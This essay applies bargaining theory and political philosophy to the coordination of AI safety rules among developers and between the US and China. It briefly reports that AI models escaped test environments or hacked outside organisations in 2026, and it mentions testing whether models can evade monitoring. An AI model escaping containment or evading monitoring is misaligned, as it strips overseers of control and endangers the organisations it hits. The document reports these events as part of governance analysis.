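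The agents labelled "either" are norm-adaptive, which means they can follow different norms in different circumstances. Such an agent starts with one norm from a list. If its partner seems to be following another norm on that list, the agent picks again, and it punishes only behaviour that fits no norm on the list. Making the second agent in the failing pair adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first adaptive raised it to 0.91. In the simpler repeated game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no norm in common.

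These scores don't show which agent gave way. An outcome counts as a success if it does well under either norm, so a pair can score 0.91 because the flexible agent always yields. The setting was also easier than real negotiations, since every agent knew its partner's payoffs and the researchers wrote the list of norms.

### The price of flexibility

If one agent accepts either norm and its partner accepts only one, they will end up following the partner's norm. Flexibility therefore prevents deadlock but leaves an agent open to exploitation. Suppose A and B each decide in advance whether to insist on their preferred test or adapt, and toss a coin if both adapt.

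| | B insists | B adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A adapts** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each party does best to insist if the other adapts, and to adapt if the other insists. The dispute over tests has become a dispute over who should be flexible. In another equilibrium, both choose at random, each insisting a third of the time, and they fail to agree in one case out of nine. A averages 2.67 and B 1.33, so both do worse than with the coin toss.

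Stastny and colleagues argue that no policy design can remove this trade-off. If A's policy is part of an equilibrium based on the largest total, and B's is part of one based on equality, then A can average at most 2 against B, and B at most 1 against A. A policy that did better against partners with other norms would no longer be part of its equilibrium, and someone could exploit it. They state this limit for any two norms, but their reasoning supports it only when each norm favours the party that follows it.

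Current language models seem to give way easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a bargaining game in which they accepted most offers, while agents built to maximise their gains often refused, and humans made concessions out of fairness. Accepting offers readily does not ensure a good deal. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks. A Claude model reached an efficient deal in 21.2% of cases and one that was both efficient and fair in 8.5%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%.

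It also matters which side is flexible. *Sharing the Road* (2026) had language models bargain over road space on behalf of an automated vehicle and a human-driven one. When only one side aimed at fairness, the agreement rate differed by 29 percentage points depending on which side it was.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

A repeated game helps parties keep a rule, but they must first choose one. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models the two stages together. Two states want different deals and hold out until one gives in, though the delay hurts both. They then carry out the chosen deal, but each could gain by breaking it until the other notices. If the states care a lot about the future, the threat of retaliation makes the deal easier to enforce. But each state also has more reason to hold out for the deal it prefers, because it will benefit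 from it for longer.

In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 1 a year more to a state than the worse one, and having no deal is worth 5 a year less than the worse one. At a discount rate of 10%, an extra 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. Holding out is then just worthwhile if the other state gives in at a rate of one half per year, because the expected gain, half of 10, equals the 5 a year lost by waiting. If both states give in at that rate, the average wait is one year. At a discount rate of 2%, the extra 1 a year is worth 50 today, so a rate of one tenth per year is enough to keep each state waiting, and the average wait is five years.

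| Discount rate | Value of the better deal's advantage | Average wait | Agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 4 months | 95% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 year | 63% |
| 2% | 50 | 5 years | 18% |

These are the slowest equilibria, and the same game has others in which one side gives in immediately. Fearon also assumes that only two deals are possible. If the parties know each other's payoffs and can propose any compromise, standard theory predicts that they will agree at once. If they are unsure of each other's payoffs, long delays can return, because a party has to hold out to show that it can tolerate delay. Tingley also studies situations in which repeated dealings are associated with less efficient outcomes, but notes that laboratory experiments have often found the opposite.

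Trade talks fit Fearon's account fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. Fearon reads the early Cold War the same way. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. But some historians think that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could have reached, in which case there was nothing to bargain over.

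Such cases make haggling over terms look like a bigger obstacle than it is overall. States don't bother to bargain hard over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, so the negotiations that people can observe are mostly ones in which enforcement looked manageable.

### Whether power decides

Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states in disputes over international communications mainly disagreed about which efficient arrangement to choose, and that their interests and relative power explain the outcomes. States created common rules for the radio spectrum, where no country could settle the matter alone, and the rules changed as the balance of power changed. They created no common rules for observing the Earth from satellites, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles.

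Power here means being able to do without an agreement. Fearon's model supports Krasner when each state knows only its own cost of waiting, because the state with the lower cost then holds out longer. When the costs are publicly known and neither side gives in at once, his formulas imply the opposite. A state that loses 2 a year by waiting gives in first 80% of the time against one that loses 8. Each side must be just likely enough to give in to keep the other waiting, and the side that loses more by waiting needs a higher chance that its opponent will soon give in. Power therefore helps a party partly because the other side believes that party can wait.

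### The dispute over perplexity

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic tests these ideas. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers base shared safety standards on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower figure means better predictions. It is equivalent to a quantity called loss. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and the conditions developers must meet before crossing it.

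Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was eager to work on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that he considers loss easy to manipulate and fears that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The report also gives his figures for four OpenAI models, which allow a comparison of two hypothetical limits. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI.

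| Model | Loss | Capability score | Loss may not fall below 0.89 | Score may not exceed 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |

The choice of measure determines who bears the burden. A developer that improves its models mainly through larger pretraining runs would do better under the limit on scores, and one that relies on reinforcement learning would do better under the limit on loss. To that extent this is a bargaining problem of the kind Stastny and colleagues describe, and both companies have said they want a common measure.

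But their arguments so far are more about accuracy than fairness. Whether loss tracks danger is a factual question, so evidence could bring the two sides closer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite the almost three years between them. He still thinks the measure is useful as one among several.

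More than two rules are possible. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan prefers a mix that includes capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. The two packages could overlap, which makes a long standoff less likely than in Fearon's model with two fixed deals. The short horizon also makes a long standoff less likely. Pachocki expects that AI could bring a cascade of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would leave each party less time to benefit from a better deal and so less reason to hold out for it.

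Fearon's point about enforcement fits the dispute better. Developers use different training data and divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexity figures are hard to compare, and a rival could not easily tell whether a developer had crossed a limit. His model predicts that such parties will discuss how to make monitoring possible, or make vague commitments, rather than bargain hard over terms. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief objected that the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. As for Krasner's claim, neither company has been able to impose its measure on the other, but the exchange was less than two weeks old when Kaplan replied.

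Agreement can be slow for reasons other than hard bargaining. In an older case, a global agreement on telecommunications services took ten years to conclude. *Global Telecommunications Rules*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the delay to the difficulty of finding common rules for countries with very different political and regulatory systems, since the rules affected employment, control of national networks and the funding of universal service. Governments may have needed much of that time to settle these issues at home.

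### Ways to settle on one rule

A focal point is an option that each party expects the others to choose because it stands out. Equal division is the usual one, but it can be wasteful when the parties differ. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), AI agents negotiating over shared resources asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds ended with a worse outcome than the agents could have reached. Requiring every developer to spend the same number of hours on testing would be easy to agree on and could fail in the same way. Precedents make better focal points, and Fearon expects them to build up when the same parties negotiate repeatedly within one institution.

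Lotteries work best in symmetric games. In the dispute over tests, a coin toss gives A 3 and B 1.5 on average, and the loser has no reason to ignore the result because it would get nothing by following a different rule. But the parties must first agree to a third idea of fairness that neither side's principle supports. Anyone who cares only about the total would always choose the full test, while anyone who cares only about the worse-off party would never choose it.

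Taking turns produces the same averages without leaving everything to one toss. It suits decisions that can be reversed with little loss. If A and B switched tests with every new model and each switch lowered both their payoffs by 0.5, B would average 1, no more than it would get by accepting the full test permanently.

A side payment can do better than either. If A pays B 1 to accept the full test, A ends up with 3 and B with 2, so B does better than under the coin toss and A does no worse. This works only if the parties can transfer payoffs with money, and they can still disagree about the amount, since any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both at least as well off as the short test.

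Parties may find it easier to agree on a procedure before they know whom it will favour. If A and B did not know which of them would gain more from the full test, each would expect 2.5 from it and 2 from the short one, and both would choose the full test. Frontier developers mostly know their positions, but they could agree now on how to choose measures for capabilities that no model has yet. A temporary rule with a fixed review date would also lower the stakes, unless the parties expect it to become permanent. At a discount rate of 10%, an advantage worth 10 if it lasts forever is worth about 1.8 if it lasts two years.

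There is some basis for such a procedure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has presented perplexity as a way to carry out the White House accord, in which companies agreed to develop standards and best practices. The accord doesn't specify how to choose between competing proposals. Deadlines could help if they are real, as in the Kennedy Round. A credible threat to go ahead without a holdout could also help. France and Germany used that threat when talks with Britain stalled over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the European single market.

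The parties can also quarrel over the procedure, because a party that expects to lose a vote will prefer a lottery. The loser will respect the result only if the chosen rule is still better for it than having no common rule. B would accept a vote for the full test, since a gain of 1 is better than nothing. If the test reduced B's gain by another 2, B would reject the result.

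## When no rule is acceptable to everyone

The rules that every party prefers to having no common rule make up the agreement set, which may be empty.

Suppose three developers are discussing how many months of outside testing a model needs before release. Each would accept some lengths but would rather have no common rule than one requiring a length it doesn't accept.

| Party | Months of testing it would accept |
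|---|---|
| A | 6 to 12 |
| B | 0 to 3 |
| C | 2 to 8 |

A and C could agree on a test of six to eight months, and B and C on one of two to three months. But A will accept no less than six months and B no more than three, so no length suits all three. C cannot solve this by proposing a compromise, because a test of 4.5 months would leave both A and B worse off than no rule.

When rules differ only in length and each party accepts an unbroken range, the lack of a rule acceptable to everyone always means that some two parties have no acceptable rule in common, so a mediator knows whose disagreement to work on. Mediation is harder when rules differ in kind, because there may be no such pair. Suppose the choices are a private audit, a government test and a public report. If A would accept only the audit or the test, B only the test or the report, and C only the report or the audit, every pair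 has a rule in common but no rule is acceptable to all three.

A and C could adopt a seven-month test without B. But if the risk is a weakest-link one, such as theft when all three hold similar models, the test would make no one much safer while B remained careless.

### Voting cycles and rules that nobody can check

Parties may also fail to adopt a rule when the agreement set contains several, for example if A, B and C would all accept any of the three procedures but rank them differently.

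| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Audit | Test | Report |
| B | Test | Report | Audit |
| C | Report | Audit | Test |

Two of the three parties prefer the audit to the test, two prefer the test to the report, and two prefer the report to the audit. Whichever procedure they choose, a majority would vote to replace it. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A lottery or a fixed order of votes would settle the choice, and everyone would prefer the result to no rule. A lottery would not settle how many months of testing to require, because whatever the result, at least one party would reject it.

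A rule can also be acceptable to everyone but impossible to check. All three developers might accept a ban on letting a model design its successor without supervision, provided the others obeyed it. But this work happens on a company's own servers, so each might suspect the others of cheating. Better monitoring could solve that problem, but it would not help A and B agree on how long to test, because each rejects the other's terms even if everyone were to comply.

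Doubts about compliance can also leave the parties with no rule they all accept, because a party may prefer having no rule to obeying one that the others will probably break.

### Gaus's test and the power of the reluctant party

The philosopher Gerald Gaus based a theory of moral authority on a similar comparison in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). On his view, a rule is justified only if each person has sufficient reason, by their own values, to prefer it to having no authoritative rule on the matter. Without such a rule, nobody has standing to demand that others act in a particular way.

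Gaus's test concerns reasons rather than bargaining tactics. If B would be better off with two months of testing than with none, it cannot defeat the two-month rule by holding out for one month. The rule does not have to be anyone's favourite.

The test gives the most power to the party that least minds having no rule. B can block any safety test longer than three months, although A and C would both accept a much longer one. Gaus acknowledged that his approach makes extensive regulation hard to justify.

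But having no rule is not neutral when harm spreads. If B releases a dangerous model without testing it, A bears some of the risk without having consented. Under the test, that harm counts only as a reason for A to accept looser rules than it would like, not as a reason for B to accept stricter ones.

### When the alternative gets worse

The agreement set depends on what happens without an agreement. Suppose each developer's ideal test length is the middle of its range (9 months for A, 1.5 for B and 5 for C), and each loses one unit of payoff for every month a rule departs from that ideal. For each unit worse that having no rule becomes for a developer, its range grows by one month at each end, though the lower end cannot go below zero.

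| What changes | A accepts | B accepts | C accepts | Agreement set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6–12 | 0–3 | 2–8 | Empty |
| No rule is 2 worse for everyone | 4–14 | 0–5 | 0–10 | 4–5 months |
| No rule is 3 worse for A alone | 3–15 | 0–3 | 2–8 | 3 months |
| No rule is 3 worse for B alone | 6–12 | 0–6 | 2–8 | 6 months |

A serious accident might make having no rule worse for everyone. A could also make having no rule worse for B alone by threatening to cut off B's supply of chips. B would then accept six months under duress, even though that is 3 units worse for B than having no rule was before the threat.

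Consent of this kind may still be worth having if the only aim is to prevent a disaster in the next few years. But it is poor evidence that the rule is fair, and B has a reason to abandon the rule as soon as it finds another supplier. Consent that follows an accident is more reliable, because the danger gives each party its own reason to accept the rule. It can still fade if people forget the accident or learn that someone exaggerated it.

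Payments make the rule more attractive instead of making refusal more painful, but they work only if the rule creates enough gain to share. Suppose a unit is worth the same to everyone. At five months, C gains 3 compared with the original situation without a rule, while A loses 1 and B loses 2. C would have to give away its entire gain to cover their losses, and at every other length the total losses exceed the total gains.

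### Modus vivendi and overlapping consensus

Even when parties agree on a rule, their reasons for accepting it affect how long it lasts. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls used the term modus vivendi for terms that each side keeps only because breaking them would not currently benefit it. His examples were a treaty between two states with conflicting aims, and toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each faith believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so each would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough.

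In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the same terms for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook. A Catholic and a Protestant might both come to think that forced belief is worthless, each on the authority of their own tradition. Rawls argued that only this kind of support stays stable when power shifts, because a group that becomes dominant still has its reasons for toleration.

A simple example shows how strong those reasons must be. Suppose two states share something worth 10, and their agreement gives each of them 5. If either breaks the agreement, they fight over the whole amount. Each state loses 2 by fighting, and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength.

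| A state's share of strength | What it expects from fighting | Self-interest alone (5) | Also values the agreement at 2 (7) | Also values the agreement at 3 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 80% | 6 | Breaks it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 95% | 7.5 | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it |

Moral support makes the agreement more durable, but the support has to be worth at least 3 for the agreement to hold at every balance of power. A weak overlapping consensus can therefore also break down.

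A modus vivendi can also outlast the balance of power that produced it, if the parties can change its terms. If one state comes to hold 80% of the strength, it expects 6 from fighting and the other expects nothing, so both would do better with a new division of 6.5 and 3.5 than with war. But the weaker state may foresee its decline and fight while the two are still equal, because fighting then is worth 3 and later deals may be worth less.

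The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, gives Rawls some support. It held through almost two decades of rivalry, and the United States withdrew only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. But the withdrawal came in 2002, a decade after the collapse, and the United States said it was responding to the threat of missiles from other states. Thirty years would also be a long time for an agreement on AI to last.

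John Gray argued in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that people whose values conflict should aim for a modus vivendi, since they can want peace without sharing a theory of justice. Rawls himself thought that a modus vivendi could develop into an overlapping consensus, as people who had accepted toleration reluctantly came to value it. If so, refusing every agreement that rests on self-interest could prevent a better one from developing.

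Both Rawls and Gaus belong to a tradition called public reason, which requires that rules be justifiable to each person from that person's own point of view. In *Against Public Reason* (2015), David Enoch objects that hardly any rule is acceptable to all actual people, so proponents appeal instead to what improved versions of those people would accept. Telling a dissenter that a more reasonable version of her would agree does not obviously respect the person she is. Gaus addresses this problem by idealising people only moderately, asking what they would accept after a respectable amount of good reasoning from their own values. This leaves more room for real disagreement, and so for the possibility that no rule is acceptable to everyone.

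Enoch also denies that acting on a judgement others reject necessarily treats them as inferiors. If A enforces a testing rule because untested models are dangerous, its reason is the danger, not that the opinion is its own. Steven Wall's *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* (2002) argues that the principle that rules need everyone's acceptance seems unjustified by its own standard, because some reasonable people reject it. One reply is that the principle applies to rules people impose on each other and is not itself such a rule. Wall's objection still has some force, because people who follow the principle will refuse to enforce rules that others think necessary.

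These criticisms matter most where someone has the power to impose a rule. A parliament persuaded by Enoch could require testing over a company's objections. Neither the United States nor China can impose a rule on the other, so each needs the other's acceptance in practice, whether or not that acceptance matters morally.

### Cooperating without a general rule

Parties that cannot agree on a rule may still agree about particular cases, as Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Harvard Law Review, 1995). For example, two people may both want to protect an endangered species, one for nature's own sake and the other in the hope that the species will yield a medicine. They can act together without deciding whose reason is correct.

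Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that researchers worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term dangers could support some of the same policies without first agreeing on which problem matters more.

Such agreements are fragile when the parties' reasons lead to different decisions in a new case. Suppose two developers both hold back a model that can help design a biological weapon, one because thieves might steal it and the other because customers might misuse it. If the next model is for internal use only, only the first developer still sees a danger, and they can't use their earlier agreement to settle the disagreement.

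Sunstein also discussed the reverse case, where people agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Constitutions often contain such principles. They are easier to adopt because each side can expect to interpret them its own way, but for the same reason they may not change what anyone does.

Parties can sometimes agree on a specific rule if it covers less. B rejects long tests partly because they would delay all its models. If the rule covered only models that could help build biological weapons, B might accept up to seven months. The agreement set would then run from six to seven months, but the rule would not cover any other models.

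Parties can also share information while each acts on its own safety standard. Suppose an AI agent from one state damages a hospital network in another. The victim thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely, and it will retaliate if it puts the chance of an attack above 40%. Assume that states report real accidents 90% of the time and falsely report attacks as accidents 30% of the time. A report of an accident then lowers the victim's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 25%, so it does not retaliate.

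Silence is also stronger evidence of an attack when a channel exists, raising the probability of one to 88% in this example. If attackers always copied what honest states do, a report would carry no information and the victim would retaliate anyway. A channel therefore works better when the sender has to supply evidence that is hard to fake, such as technical logs.

### The United States and China in 2026

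The American and Chinese governments tried several of these methods in 2026. In May, they agreed in Beijing to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That summer, AI models escaped from test environments or hacked outside organisations in both countries. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one involving Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

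The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of talks in September, as udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. On the 24th, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Donald Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi was more cautious and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

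The summit produced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and China's announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describe the same two steps. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", while Xinhua still called it "artificial intelligence". Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires a developer to test, delay or withhold anything.

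Washington's main reason for avoiding stricter terms is its lead in AI. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Trump told journalists after the summit that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead. Bessent added a security argument in November. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese models are dangerous and that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against them.

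In a speech on November 10, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also gave reasons for talking. He wanted to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The former American officials in Chow's article gave a more self-interested reason, that talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable.

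Chinese officials favour coordination but object to American measures that hold their companies back. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, saw a growing need for cooperation, and that the foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering" after his September essay. The essay called for slower development and for continued limits on China's access to chips. Chinese officials may see a proposal to slow AI development as an attempt to keep China behind.

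Three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. At the meeting, Xi asked that the two sides coordinate more closely on AI safety and constructively manage the differences they could not yet resolve.

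Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit the same day that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, in the wording of Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*. The headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) uses "robust" instead of "globalist", which would extend his opposition to strong domestic rules. On November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application.

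If "globalist" is the right word, the two statements are compatible, since guardrails between two countries don't require a global regulator. They still mark a change from September. KJZZ notes that technology outages in the United States had put Trump under pressure, and one possible explanation is that this may have made the lack of a rule look worse to him. An announcement without terms is weak evidence that the agreement set has grown.

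Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The same article asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

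The two governments' positions therefore differ by subject.

| Subject | United States | China | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Intends to stay ahead | Opposes measures that hold back its companies | No common rule |
| Testing before release | Expects to exchange good practice | Wants coordination on safety risks | No common requirement |
| Serious incidents | Supports a direct channel | Supports a direct channel | Agreement to set one up |
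| Military decisions | Wants humans involved in major actions | Wants AI under human control | A spoken understanding without published terms |

There seems to be no limit on the pace of development that both Washington and Beijing would accept. Washington would want any limit to preserve its lead, and Beijing has little reason to accept one that did. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans judge their lead more by their anxiety about China than by benchmarks, so no lead may ever feel big enough to permit a slowdown. But public refusals do not prove that no acceptable rule exists, because both governments have reasons to overstate their demands.

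The incident channel avoids this problem because it does not restrict the race and gives each government information it wants. Its value will depend on what counts as an incident and how quickly the two sides report one. A laboratory that reports an escaped agent also reveals something about its capabilities and its weak security.

Human control of military AI could become an overlapping consensus, because each government has its own reasons to keep command of its forces. For now it resembles Sunstein's abstract agreements. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both governments also face pressure to abandon the principle. An Atlantic Council analyst told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, and Frudd reports that the Pentagon plans a new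 command for autonomous warfare. The principle will be hardest to keep when one side could lose a battle by waiting for a human to decide.

The wider relationship between the United States and China is closer to a modus vivendi. On December 1, Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it, but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that American and Chinese military officials met twice in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters. Such talks can succeed without agreement about who should lead in AI. Rawls's theory implies that the talks will be at risk if one side comes to believe it can win outright.

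Disputes have continued since Shenzhen. On November 30, the US government warned American companies that new Chinese regulations had made doing business in China riskier. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that American restrictions were the real source of risk and that the chip rules were an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026).

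In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments would then move from exchanging information to comparing safety standards. They had set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to udn, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Because officials have prepared the AI dialogue through the trade talks, a breakdown over tariffs or chips could also halt the dialogue. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

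## Many rule-makers at once

Washington and Beijing have no common rule on testing AI, but developers already answer to several rule-makers. OpenAI has duties under California law and the EU's AI Act, and it also has its own safety policy. No single body decides which of these rules takes priority. Whether this arrangement lasts depends largely on what the rule-makers do when their rules conflict.

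### Polycentric orders, plural orders and fragmentation

Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) argued that many independent centres of government could work as a system if they took each other into account when competing, made contracts and joint ventures, or turned to a central body to settle disputes. Whether the centres in a given city did so was a question of fact. Their argument opposed mid-twentieth-century reformers, who called the overlapping towns and agencies of American cities a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to merge them into one large unit.

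A polycentric order has several independent centres of rule-making whose remits overlap and which can adjust to one another. In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom admitted that the original paper had neglected the general rules within which the centres adjust, and he denied that such orders are always efficient. A polycentric order works well only if each centre matches the scale of the problem it handles, the centres cooperate where joint action is worthwhile, and someone can resolve their conflicts.

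In a plural normative order, the same conduct falls under several systems of norms, none supreme over the others. Scholars of legal pluralism give examples such as a Muslim banker whose state allows interest on loans but whose religion forbids it. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, explain that a single system of norms usually has meta-rules that determine which norm takes priority. Two separate systems may share no such rules.

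Suppose a developer finds a flaw in a released model. One regulator requires the developer to publish the flaw within three days, and another forbids publication until the flaw is repaired, which takes 30 days. The developer is in a plural normative order, since both rules apply and neither outranks the other. If the regulators ignore each other, their rules are fragmented, and the developer must break one. If they agree to accept a confidential report within three days and a public one after the repair, they have begun to form a polycentric order.

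Many differences cause no such collision. A developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's.

### Why several centres can be stable

Several rule-makers can each fit their rules to local conditions. In the 1970s, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments in several American cities. They never found a large centralised department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But some tasks suited larger units. Policing was most efficient in metropolitan areas where many departments ran their own patrols and only a few organisations ran crime laboratories and radio systems.

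Separate centres can also try different rules and copy what works. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Elinor Ostrom, Burger and colleagues argued that these parallel experiments also provide redundancy. They make it much less likely that every place in a region suffers a disastrous mistake, though they do not make a mistake less likely in any one place.

The strength of this argument depends on whether failures spread. Suppose ten regions regulate the same danger and each rule has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others.

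| | One common rule | Ten separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of regions where the rule fails | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that it fails in all ten | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chance that it fails in at least one | 10% | 65% |

Separate rules nearly eliminate the chance of a general disaster if a failure harms only the region where it happens. But they raise that chance from 10% to 65% if one failure harms everybody, as with a weakest-link risk. Even when harms are local, separate rules help less if regulators copy each other's mistakes.

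Overlapping regulators can protect against weakest-link risks if each can stop a model everywhere. If three regulators each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time and their tests are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if each also wrongly blocks 10% of safe models, together they will block about 27% of safe models. No such set of vetoes exists for AI. California and the EU both regulate OpenAI, but neither can keep a model off the market worldwide.

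Nested institutions help cooperation among many rule-makers last by settling disputes at the lowest level that can handle them. For centuries, farmers on the canals around Valencia in Spain have taken disputes over water to a court of their own elected officials, which meets every Thursday and keeps a dispute between two farmers from spreading to their villages.

### Evidence from forests, pastures and canals

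Elinor Ostrom is best known for her work on common-pool resources such as fisheries and forests, which are hard to fence off and where each person's use leaves less for the rest. Many scholars had assumed that users would ruin these resources unless a government or a private owner managed them. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* compared management arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had collapsed, and identified eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share.

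Later field studies mostly support her. Researchers compiled a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that farmer-run systems generally produced more rice and distributed water more fairly than government-run ones. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues describe how the government replaced five farmer-run systems with Chiregad, a single system with modern engineering. It never delivered water reliably to more than two of the villages because its designers had ignored the farmers' rules for sharing water and maintenance.

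The same review compares grassland across three countries. About three-quarters of the pasture had degraded in the Russian part and more than a third in the Chinese part, but only a tenth in Mongolia, where herders had kept their traditional group ownership. This is weaker evidence than the Nepalese comparison because it covers only three countries, which differ in many ways besides ownership.

Laboratory experiments show how users of a shared resource can restrain themselves. Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave groups of eight people tokens to invest in such a resource. A group earned the most if it invested 36 tokens in total, but self-interested players would be expected to invest 64. Groups that could not talk invested even more. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own fines earned 90% of the maximum, even after paying the fines.

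Imposed rules can work less well than conversation. In a field experiment in Colombia, villagers played a game in which they chose how much wood to take from a forest. Villagers in five communities discussed how much to take. Those in five others faced an outside rule that set the ideal limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, and they took more.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the eight principles against 91 studies and 77 cases. At least twice as many cases supported each principle as contradicted it. Most of the opposition came from theoretical papers, whose support for the principles averaged 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 across all the studies.

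Nested layers of organisation, the principle most relevant to a polycentric order, had the weakest statistical support. Its link with success was significant only at the 10% level, while the others all met the usual 5% threshold. The review also relied on the original researchers' judgements of success, and a correlation does not show that a principle caused that success. For example, communities whose members already trust each other may find it easier both to design good rules and to look after a forest.

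### Which principles carry over to AI

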